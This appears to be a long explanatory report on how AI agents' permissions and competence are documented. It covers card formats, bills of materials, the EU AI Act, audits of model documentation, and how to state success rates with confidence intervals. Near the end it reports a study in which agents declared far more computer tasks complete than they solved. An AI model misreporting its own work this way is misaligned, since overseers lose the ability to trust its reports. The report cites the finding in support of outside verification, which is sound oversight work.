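An AI bill of materials lists what a system is made of. The idea comes from software security, where a company that learns of a flaw in a code library needs to find every product that contains it. The security organisation OWASP has proposed a version for agents. *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)* (van Bussel, 2026) explains that it would list an agent's models, tools and other dependencies in existing inventory formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX. The refund agent's inventory would identify version 4 of the model and version 2.1 of the refund software, which an agent card does not.

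These formats can hold some performance data, but a list of parts doesn't show how well they work together. Since version 1.5, released in 2023, CycloneDX has allowed a model's entry to include a model card with performance metrics, confidence intervals and technical limitations. SPDX 3.0 also has fields for a model's metrics and limitations. The 188 successes in 200 trials still wouldn't fit in a model's entry, because they measure the model, harness and tools working together. A reader who found a benchmark score there would have to guess how far it applied to refunds.

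Golpayegani and colleagues divide an AI Card, which covers a whole system in one use, into nine sections: general information, intended use, key components, data processing, human involvement, risks, quality, planned changes, and regulations and certificates. The unusually detailed section on human involvement records whether the people affected by a decision know that an AI system is involved, and whether they can opt out of, challenge, correct or reverse its output. In the refund agent's card, this section would show whether a supplier can contest a refusal.

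AI Cards come closest to recording competence in their quality section, where Golpayegani and colleagues recommend a chart showing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An accuracy figure is more informative than a claim that success is likely, but a point on a chart doesn't show how many trials were run or what kind of invoices the testers used. Some of the students who reviewed the format noticed similar gaps and asked for the system's limitations and for information about tests, including known problems and the date of testing.

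Limits can also appear under risks. Golpayegani and colleagues' example is an imaginary system that watches students during online exams and raises an alarm if they behave suspiciously. Its developer found that it might be less accurate for students with darker skin and might raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses. The visual card only summarises such risks, but the machine-readable version can include the details. An instructor who knew about the problem with glasses could discount some of the alarms, so the machine-readable version is more useful to an overseer in this case.

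AI Cards have a field for the "AI capability" behind a use, which records the kind of ability but not how good the system is at it. IBM's vocabulary for describing AI systems has a similar entry, *Capability*, for abilities such as reading comprehension or code generation. The entry links each ability to the tasks that require it, but has no field for how good the system is. This information can help a buyer search a catalogue for systems described as able to read documents, but not choose between them.

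### Policy Cards

Policy Cards are the most precise of these formats about what an agent may do. Each rule specifies who acts, what they do, what they do it to, under which condition, and whether the effect is to allow, deny or escalate. In Mavračić's example for a bank, an agent may pay up to 2,000 by itself if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee isn't new and a few other conditions are met. A payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee needs a person's approval. A match with a sanctions list blocks the payment. The refund agent's limit would fit into such a rule as the condition `amount <= 500`.

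Software can check rules in this form for gaps. For example, the three payment rules that Mavračić selects for the paper don't cover a low-risk payment of 2,500 to a known payee, so the bank would need another rule or a default.

The card has ten sections. Some set out which events to log, who reviews them and which failures trigger an immediate review. The performance figures in another section are targets. The bank's agent, for instance, should break its rules in no more than 1 per cent of payment attempts over 30 days. Somebody has to compare the logs with the card to learn whether the agent meets that target.

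Some rules also depend on facts about competence that the card does not contain. Under Mavračić's card for a medical triage assistant, the assistant may propose a routine category only if its confidence score is at least 0.8. Otherwise, the case goes to a person. This protects patients only if the assistant is right in the cases where its score is high.

### A profile with room for evidence

Van Bussel's Agent Capability and Profile Model proposes a common format for describing what agents, platforms, tools and models offer, so that they can be compared. It is one person's draft, not an adopted standard, and it expires on 27 December 2026. A profile can cover supported features, trust, prices, service levels, data protection and rules for passing work to other agents, but only two top-level fields are required.

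Each feature has one of four support levels. "Native" means that the system supports the feature directly, "emulated" that it relies on a workaround, "partial" that there are important limitations, and "none" that the feature is absent. The "none" level is an improvement on an agent card because it lets a provider list absent abilities, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested. A missing entry then means that nobody has assessed the feature. The levels don't measure how well a system uses a feature, so one with native image input can still misread a third of the invoices it receives.

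The profile also has a trust level, which runs from "untrusted" through "sandboxed", "verified" and "attested" to "enterprise". The provider can support the chosen level with an attestation that gives an issuer, a method, a link to evidence and an expiry date. The level names suggest more checking than the draft requires. "Verified" can mean that the provider checked its own claims, and the format doesn't stop a provider from choosing "enterprise" with no evidence. Van Bussel acknowledges this in the draft's first principle, "Claims, not contracts", and advises readers to test a feature themselves if safety depends on it.

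The evidence link also belongs to the trust section, which covers the whole profile, while the entry for each feature has only an identifier, a support level, a version constraint and notes. An auditor who followed the link might find an excellent security audit but nothing about invoices. The format doesn't distinguish promised service figures from measured ones either, so a stated uptime of 99.9 per cent could be a promise or a measurement. Attaching a source and a date to each claim, as the refund file does in part with its `supplied_by` field, would make the evidence much easier to use.

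Van Bussel also describes HACP, a protocol for agents that control physical hardware. It combines labels with enforcement. Every tool has a risk level from zero to three, and a session must not run a tool whose level is above the session's configured maximum. This restriction works as a contract, but it protects people only if each tool's level is correct.

### Is access described better than competence?

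| Format | Access | Competence | Limits | Evidence | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card (A2A 1.0) | How to reach and log in to the agent, not what the agent itself can reach | Skills with no success rate | Free text only | No field for test results | Agent version |
| Tool annotations (MCP) | Whether a tool changes, destroys or reaches outside | None | None | None | None |
| AI bill of materials | Components, including tools | Optional metrics for the model | Optional, for the model | Optional links to documentation | Version of each component |
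| AI Card | Components and types of data | Accuracy and other qualities | Mainly under risks | Certificates and component documents | System and card versions |
| Policy Card | Permitted, forbidden and referred actions | Targets, not results | Conditions on each rule | Events and fields to log | Card version |
| ACPM draft | Tool protocols, isolation and network access | Support level with no success rate | "Partial" or "none", with notes | Optional link for the whole profile | Optional version of the system |

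These formats describe access in more detail than competence. All of them have structured fields for at least some aspect of access, but only bills of materials and AI Cards have a place for measured performance, and those two mainly serve people who document or audit a system. Software reads agent cards when it chooses an agent and tool annotations when it decides whether to ask for approval, and neither format includes a success rate.

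The difference probably comes from how people obtain the information. An operator who sets a limit of €500 can copy it into a file. To state a success rate, the operator has to choose test cases, decide what counts as success, run the trials, and repeat them when the model or software changes.

But access is still not well described. A Policy Card can state the refund agent's limit as a precise rule, but it doesn't show that the payment software applies that rule. An A2A agent card doesn't show which tools and accounts the agent has, which is much of what the people responsible for agents want to know. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners at companies expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives. The interviewees also asked for "agent cards", but they meant something like a nutrition label for staff, not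 the A2A file. They wanted each card to name the agent's owner and developer, and to list its inputs and outputs, the tools and agents it interacts with, its direct abilities and expected behaviour, its level of autonomy and an assessment of its risks.

They also wanted evidence of least privilege, meaning an agent has only the permissions its task requires. Agents often run with the permissions of the employee who built them. One healthcare practitioner described how someone with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacked that access. The colleague could then get the records through the agent. An A2A card for that agent could be accurate in every field without revealing the problem.

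The practitioners did not list a success rate, although "expected behaviours" comes close. They may have been more worried about what agents could access than about how often agents made mistakes. Elsayed and Jones, who work for the AI governance company Credo AI, would include both. They propose using software to fill in a card's permissions directly from the platform the agent runs on, test the agent continually and add the latest results to the card.

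## What does the law require, and how much is documented in practice?

The marketplace could correctly fill in an agent card for its refund agent without including the agent's success rate. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires more, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, whose providers must document what the systems can do and where they fail.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and watching students during exams, so the imaginary exam monitor in Golpayegani and colleagues' AI Card would be high-risk. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. Refunding suppliers is not on the list, so the refund agent would almost certainly not be high-risk.

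### What the AI Act asks for

Under Article 11, a provider must write technical documentation for the authorities and for the bodies that certify products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, including the system's version and intended purpose, its "capabilities and limitations in performance", its expected overall accuracy, and its accuracy for particular groups of people. The provider must also describe the test data, explain why its metrics suit the system, and include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. If the Act covered the refund agent, this documentation would include the 200 trials and the result of 188 successes.

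The organisation that uses the system receives a different document, the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to state the system's capabilities and limitations, including the accuracy the provider found in testing and any known circumstances that could change it. It doesn't explicitly require them to state the number of trials. The organisation could therefore read "94 per cent accurate" without learning whether the provider had tested 200 cases or 20, while the authorities could find that number in the test reports.

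Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too readily, and override or stop it. This standard is demanding because even when the provider supplies complete documentation, a clerk may have no time to use it.

Providers must also register high-risk systems listed in Annex III in the EU database established by Article 71. The registration form in Annex VIII covers the provider, the system's name and purpose, and a short description of its inputs and how it works. It has no separate field for accuracy, so a reader would have to look for any accuracy figures in the instructions for use, which most providers must attach. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the public can see most of the database, but only certain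 national authorities can see entries in some security-related areas. Systems for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity go into national databases instead.

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent. The model's developer must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the authorities. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". So the marketplace could expect some documentation for version 4 of its model, but not for the model combined with the refund software and its two tools.

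Very little of this has to be machine-readable. Annex IV names no file format, and the instructions for use may come "in an appropriate digital format or otherwise" (RGPD's *Article 13*), so a printed booklet could comply. The main exception is the database. The Act's preamble calls for its public entries to be "easily navigable, understandable and machine-readable" (reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 71*). Since August 2026, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request machine-readable documentation from market surveillance authorities if they need it for their work. Article 50 requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but these identify the content as artificial rather than describe the system's abilities.

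### Which duties apply in December 2026?

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Main readers | Machine-readable? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Authorities and certification bodies | Not required | Starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
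| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Organisations using the system | Not required | Same dates |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | People overseeing the system | Not required | Same dates |
| Public database (Articles 49 and 71) | Anyone, with exceptions | Yes | Formally applies, but probably has little effect yet |
| General-purpose model documentation (Article 53) | Authorities and companies building on the model | Not required | Has applied since 2 August 2025 |

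It is unclear when providers must start registering high-risk systems in the database. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in the fifth. Read literally, the Act has required registration since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the first section, so providers probably don't have to register until those rules apply in December 2027.

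The delay will also affect which systems must comply after the new dates. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply to it will not have to comply unless it significantly changes the design, and it can keep selling new units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Under another change made by the Omnibus, when a company adapts somebody else's AI system for a high-risk use, the original provider will have to share its documentation and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". Overseers need this information, but a provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

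A provider may also claim that a system with a use listed in Annex III poses no significant risk. It must still register the system, document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request, but it no longer has to summarize them on the registration form. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to challenge a doubtful exemption.

For now, then, most documentation of what AI systems can do is voluntary, apart from the documentation of general-purpose models.

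### What do 97,940 bills of materials contain?

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) report the largest count of voluntary documentation. They collected records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and kept those with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they used an OWASP program to generate a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format from the model's page and files. This produced 97,940 usable bills of materials.

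All of them contained the four fields that the program counts as required: the format's name, the format's version, a serial number and the file's version. None of these fields describes the model, and software can fill them in without reading any documentation. Fields about the model were left empty much more often.

| Field | Share of files containing it |
|---|---|
| Four required fields | 100% |
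| Licence | 73.1% |
| Type of tokenizer (the part that splits text into units) | 61.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.2% |
| Intended use, performance metric and five other model-card fields | 0% |

A file can be valid and nearly empty because a validity check tests only its form. The program confirms that software can parse the file and that the expected parts are present. A model entry for the refund agent could look like this and pass:

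```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:7c1d2f04-5b8e-4a39-9d60-2e4f8b13a6c5",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "model-a",
      "description": "No description available" }
  ]
}
```

Almost every file in the study had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text. The program's completeness score has a similar weakness. Required fields account for 20 of its 100 points, and scores ranged from 46.6 for the emptiest file to 68.7 for the best. An overseer who saw only a score of 50 might think half the useful information was there.

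The zeros suggest a different explanation, that the program either never looks for the information or puts it somewhere else in the file. If just 1 per cent of the models' pages had stated a performance metric and the program had copied it, about 980 files would contain one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face model cards. Its sample was much smaller and more varied, but it is not credible that none of the nearly 98,000 models' pages stated a metric when so many cards in that sample did.

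Some descriptions may also be missing because of the program, which probably wrote many of the placeholders itself. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 files by hand, but they compared the extracted scores with the program's reports, not the original model cards, so this check could not have found information the program missed.

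The program can't be the only cause of the other low figures. Among models whose pages cited a paper and named a dataset, 49 per cent of the files listed technical limitations, compared with 7 per cent where the pages did neither. Both groups went through the same program, so most of the difference probably comes from what developers wrote. The 16.7 per cent figure is best read as the share of models whose limitations the program could find. The share with some written limitation is probably higher.

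### Do people find more than software does?

People who read model cards themselves find more, but how much depends on the models and on what the readers count as documented. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read the cards of 500 popular models that classify the sentiment of a text. They recorded whether the information for each of the 39 elements in Hugging Face's template was complete, partial or missing. About 80 per cent of the cards lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and 96 per cent had nothing on bias, risks and limitations.

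Mamirov and colleagues found better documentation in their 100 cards. About 60 per cent listed out-of-scope uses, which are uses the developer does not recommend, and about 65 per cent covered safety evaluation. However, cards that mentioned safety or limitations often did so superficially. The studies' results differ partly because the higher figures count even a brief mention. The samples also differ. Kadasi and colleagues studied one kind of model, of which the 100 most popular accounted for over 99.99 per cent of downloads. Better documented models also tended to be more popular, so a typical user probably sees a better card than the 96 per cent figure implies.

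Even good documentation can be hard for software to find. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage and 52 for evaluation. A program that looks for the heading "Results" will miss a section called "How well does it work?", though a person can see that both cover the same subject. This is a strong practical reason to standardize field names, even if developers write nothing new.

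### What do the makers of deployed agents disclose?

A model card would not give the marketplace enough information about a complete agent anyway. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, agents that operate a web browser and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent in public sources, then gave the companies that developed the agents four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

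Most of the basic facts were available, but information on safety was often missing. Overall, 227 of the 1,350 fields had no public information, compared with 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Developers reported capability benchmark results for nine agents. The paper lists four agents with a system card specific to the agent (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but a case study in the same paper gives the number as two.

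These figures cover only what companies disclosed. Some companies may have run tests that they did not publish, or shared results privately with large customers, but people who can't see those results can't rely on them. The agents that act most freely were also not the best documented. Perplexity's browser agent Comet, for example, gives the user little opportunity to intervene during a task, and Staufer and colleagues found no benchmark results, agent-specific safety evaluation or outside testing for it.

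Almost all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish extensive documentation. Staufer and colleagues deliberately excluded that documentation and recorded only what was specific to the agent. That is the right choice for an overseer, who has to judge the whole system. It also exposes a gap in the AI Act, which requires documentation of the underlying model and will require documentation of systems with a high-risk use. These requirements largely leave out general-purpose agents that nobody offers for such a use.

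### Should more fields be compulsory?

Mamirov and colleagues attribute thin voluntary documentation to the cost of testing and record-keeping, fear of revealing trade secrets, poor coordination between teams, and competing templates. They add that users and regulators have few ways to check whether documentation is complete, so a company gains little by doing the work well. A legal duty would give companies a stronger reason to document well, and it would stop a careful company from losing sales to a competitor that leaves out its bad results. Staufer and colleagues also conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

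The cost of testing is harder to justify on a small scale. If the marketplace pays a clerk €6 to check each of 200 test claims, one round of testing costs €1,200, far less than the €10,000 it would lose on every 1,000 claims by believing a false success rate of 99 per cent. Repeating the test after each of 12 updates a year would cost €14,400, which a business with only a few hundred claims could not justify. A student who shares a model for free would have even less reason to pay. The European Union says one reason for the Omnibus is that compliance has been more burdensome than it expected, and it will let smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation.

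Compulsory fields can also produce useless entries. In the bills of materials, the required fields were complete because software could generate them, but the description field almost always contained nothing useful. A developer who must fill in a "limitations" field can write "the system may make mistakes", which is true of every AI system. Completed fields can be inaccurate too. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of developers overstated their models' performance.

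Compulsory fields are best justified when the list is short and the system can do real damage. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 fields for high-impact models, in a common machine-readable format. These include intended use, known risks and the exact names of the main benchmarks. For an agent, the list should also cover the configuration tested and the kinds of cases on which it fails. Specific questions are harder to answer with a stock phrase. Answering "On which invoices did the agent make the most errors?" requires a test, unlike answering "What are its limitations?"

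The form should also accept "not tested" as an answer. If the law required a number, some providers would supply an unreliable one, and the software that filters cases would treat it like a reliable one. The software could instead send every Polish invoice to a clerk if the refund agent's entry for them read "not tested".

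## How can a record state how well a system performs?

An entry that reads "188 successes in 200 trials" is more useful than "not tested", but only if the reader knows how the tester arrived at it. A fuller competence entry for the refund agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "about": "competence",
  "task": "match a refund claim to the correct invoice",
  "conditions": "random sample of September claims; English, one currency",
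  "configuration": "model-a version 4; refund-desk 2.1; read_invoices, issue_refund",
  "successes": 188,
  "trials": 200,
  "interval_95": [0.90, 0.97],
  "scoring_rule": "same invoice as two clerks chose; no answer is a failure",
  "evaluator": "outside tester, paid by the operator",
  "date": "2026-10-14"
}
```

A reader needs to know the conditions and configuration behind a result, as well as its date and who evaluated the system. The date shows whether the result predates an update, and the evaluator's identity matters because a seller has a reason to publish only its best result.

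The scoring rule is easy to forget because a score looks clear without one. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Two programs calculated the same total error for the same model and text, but one divided it by the number of tokens and reported 5.47, while the other divided it by the number of words and reported 8.79. The paper also cites two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The scores differed because the testers had used different software to run the test.

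Developers often report scores without naming the metric. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, tried to fill in a short reporting form for three published models. For one of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, the completed form has no metric for six of the 11 capability scores and no safety results. Readers can't compare the model's scores of 842 on one programming test and 21.3 on another without knowing what each number counts.

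### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a tester runs only 40 trials and the agent succeeds in 38, or 95 per cent. Luck has a large influence on a sample this small. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 83 to 99 per cent. The agent could be getting as many as one claim in six wrong, or fewer than one in 100. The interval includes the 98.1 per cent above which reviewing the agent's work is no longer worthwhile, so 40 trials are too few to show whether the marketplace needs a clerk.

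A perfect run is the quickest way to show that the agent is above that threshold. For 95 per cent confidence, the run of n claims has to be so long that an agent at exactly 98.1 per cent would get them all right less than 5 per cent of the time:

0.981ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.981 ≈ 156.

The tester therefore needs about 160 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 250. Good agents will often fall short of this standard, because an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time has only about a one in five chance of completing 160 trials without an error.

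The marketplace's decision to let routine claims through also looks less certain given the interval. The agent matched 178 of 180 routine claims, or 98.9 per cent, but the interval runs from 96.0 to 99.9 per cent. If the true rate is 96 per cent, skipping review loses €6,800 per 1,000 claims. If it is 99.9 per cent, requiring review wastes about €5,700. Skipping review is still the better choice, and random checks on the claims that the filter lets through will narrow the range over time. For the unusual claims, 20 trials were plenty, because ten successes give an interval of 27 to 73 per cent, and review is worthwhile at every rate in that range.

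These calculations assume that the tester drew the claims at random from those the agent will handle, and that the agent's errors don't cluster. Two hundred claims from three suppliers would give much less information than the formula suggests.

### Predicting success on untested tasks

A success rate covers only the kind of work tested. An ability profile is meant to go further by estimating the more general abilities that a task requires. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this with the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that the athlete cleared 85 per cent of all attempts, because the percentage depends on the height of the bar.

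Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built such profiles for 15 language models. They first wrote instructions for rating questions on 18 scales, each running from 0, where a question makes no demand on the ability, to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. A puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o then used these instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

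Zhou and colleagues then estimated each model's level on each scale. To measure Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, for example, they took the questions that placed no higher demand on any other scale. They calculated the share the model answered correctly at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50 per cent, in this case 4.3.

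The ability score depends less on the choice of questions than an average does. Llama answered 62 per cent of the natural science questions correctly. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest of these questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40 per cent, but the ability score would stay at 4.3. However, a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for an overseer. A marketplace that needs 98 per cent would have to look at much easier questions.

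The last step is to compare a new question with the profile. If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low. For their main test, Zhou and colleagues used a statistical program that learned from each model's results which ratings went with success. It also accounted for how easy the answer was to guess.

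They scored the predictions by AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. For comparison, they trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of each question.

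| Questions to predict | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, question text | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The ratings help most on unfamiliar material, where an overseer most needs a prediction. But the predictions are also less accurate there, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the range of tasks and a shortage of very hard questions. That shortage probably matters more now, because the best models of 2026 are far stronger than o1. The questions were also all text, and few required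 a model to act over several steps as an agent does.

On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities had an average calibration error of about four percentage points, while the review threshold allows the refund agent fewer than two errors per 100 claims. The marketplace could therefore use a profile to decide which foreign invoices to test first, but the profile would be a poor reason to let them through unchecked.

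Readers can also mistake AUROC for accuracy. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, says the method predicts performance with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which isn't the share of predictions that were correct.

### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues applied the idea to workplaces. They profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions, using their own list of 18 capabilities. They dropped two capabilities because GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed about how much the questions demanded them, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one often demanded others too. They also surveyed employees in six job domains and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity,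 divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most.

Performance varied more between abilities than between systems. All six systems were good at factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weaker at planning actions and reasoning about objects. The employees gave planning some of the highest weights in nearly every activity, so this weakness could matter in most jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of the others at planning.

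Prunty and colleagues score a system for an activity by taking a weighted geometric mean of its capability levels. A system with levels of 9 and 1 on two equally important capabilities scores 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The weak capability pulls the score down more, as it should if the work requires both.

The score doesn't show whether 3 is good enough, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not what level the work required. The score can therefore rank systems but isn't a probability of success. Prunty and colleagues recommend it for choosing what to pilot. Their check on the profiling method used simulated systems that followed the method's own assumptions, so it doesn't show whether abilities combine this way in real systems. For the marketplace, a profile might produce a shortlist of agents, but each agent would still have to match a few hundred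 real claims.

Profiles may also reduce the need for some tests. *SkillEval* (2026) used the answers of 3,048 models to learn how difficult each question is and which skills it needs. It can then estimate a new model's profile from a small number of answers, and this was tested on 200 further models. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats a coding agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for the harness. This worked very well for new pairings, but only when both the model and the harness had appeared in earlier tests. An entry would have to name both for this method to be usable.

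### A common format for test results

Test results are scattered across papers, company blogs and leaderboards, in formats that software can't easily combine. Batzner and colleagues set up Every Eval Ever, a shared JSON format and public collection, to bring these results together. Each file records who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores, along with each score's meaning and uncertainty. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

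Individual answers can reveal errors that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three models and compared the answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero. The rerun produced real answers, which scored low but above zero. Anyone who saw only the average from the official run would have blamed the model for what was probably a fault in that run.

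The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude much of what people have already published. As a result, many files lack the information recommended in this section. When each of the 31 source formats is weighted equally, only 30 per cent of results include the number of samples behind the score, which a reader needs to calculate an interval. Only 23 per cent include the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

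*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that warns readers about such gaps. The project is separate from the similarly named EvalCards. The tool combines results from Every Eval Ever with information about the benchmarks and models, then flags missing settings, thin documentation, results from a single source and scores that disagree. It shows researchers the exact fields that are missing and gives policymakers a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

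Reuel and colleagues used the tool to audit public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 result entries, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test, most often the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Every entry for an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation's plan and limits. Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outside parties filled in an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic fields, and the developers filled in none. Some developers may have given their settings in documents the tool did not read. A missing setting doesn't make a score wrong, but it does stop a reader from checking it.

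Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 groups (51.9 per cent).

That last figure is less alarming given that, among all combinations with results from several parties, only 7.2 per cent diverged by more than 5 per cent, perhaps because many of those parties had not reported the same metric. Chance can also produce differences above the 5 per cent threshold. If two testers each draw 200 questions at random for a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, their results will differ by more than five percentage points about a fifth of the time. But chance alone is unlikely to explain disagreement in half of the groups, and with so few results from a second tester, most errors of this kind would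 go unnoticed.

### Updating the record from real work

Once the refund agent is running, the marketplace can learn from its daily results as well as from tests. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes that an agent keep a machine-readable record of its goals, permissions, tools and competence, called a "self-model", and consult it before acting. Yang uses "self-aware" only in this functional sense and doesn't claim such an agent would be conscious.

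The self-model keeps a separate probability distribution for competence at each kind of task and updates it with verified successes and failures. In the simplest version, the record starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After the refund agent's 188 successes and 12 failures, the estimated success rate is 189 ÷ 202, or 93.6 per cent. If the agent then gets only 40 of its next 50 claims right, the estimate falls to 229 ÷ 252, or 90.9 per cent. An outcome counts for less if the task was only loosely similar or if the person or program that checked it is less reliable.

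Under Yang's design, the agent can't certify its own record. It may suggest changes, but only outside services can write the official fields. For example, information about permissions comes from the permission system, and information about competence comes from hidden tests and verified tasks. This is one company's proposal, with no implementation or experiments behind it.

There is good evidence for keeping the agent away from its own marks, however. *CURA* (2026) compared what two agents said about their work with the results of 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent solved 290 tasks but declared 331 complete, so a log based on its statements would show a success rate of 92 per cent instead of 80. The weaker one solved 113 and declared 214 complete. An overseer couldn't apply a standard correction either, because 80.7 per cent of the stronger agent's declarations were right and only 44.9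 per cent of the weaker one's. The weaker agent admitted failure 142 times and the stronger one never did. (Whether models can estimate their chances before they start is a separate question.)

Outside verification can also be biased. A supplier who receives too little will complain, but one who receives too much may not, so a log based on complaints would make the agent look better than it is. If clerks check only unusual claims, a log of their findings would make the agent look worse than it is. The marketplace should estimate the agent's overall success rate from a random sample of claims and use complaints mainly to find particular faults.

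Proposals differ on what to do with old results after the model or software is updated. Yang would either give old estimates less weight or require new tests. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026), a report by the company SinapisAI, is stricter. It keeps the old profile as a description of the old version and requires new evidence for the new one. Its profiles also separate measured scores from predicted ones. The stricter rule on updates is better for a file that software uses to skip human review, because the software can't detect that a figure describes an earlier version.

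### Why a test can understate ability

A test measures what a system did in one set-up, and somebody else may get better results from the same model. Clearer instructions, a worked example, a better tool or more time can raise a score. The 15-point gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores came from the test software alone.

Batzner and colleagues compared two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, an agent benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. Switching from one harness to the other substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's, so no fixed allowance can correct for the harness's effect on a score.

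The score also depends on how the questions are designed. Zhou and colleagues point out that a test can combine ten easy sums into one question and mark the whole answer wrong if a single sum is wrong. The score will then be low even if the model is good at arithmetic. The score will be too high if the model saw the questions during training and remembers the answers.

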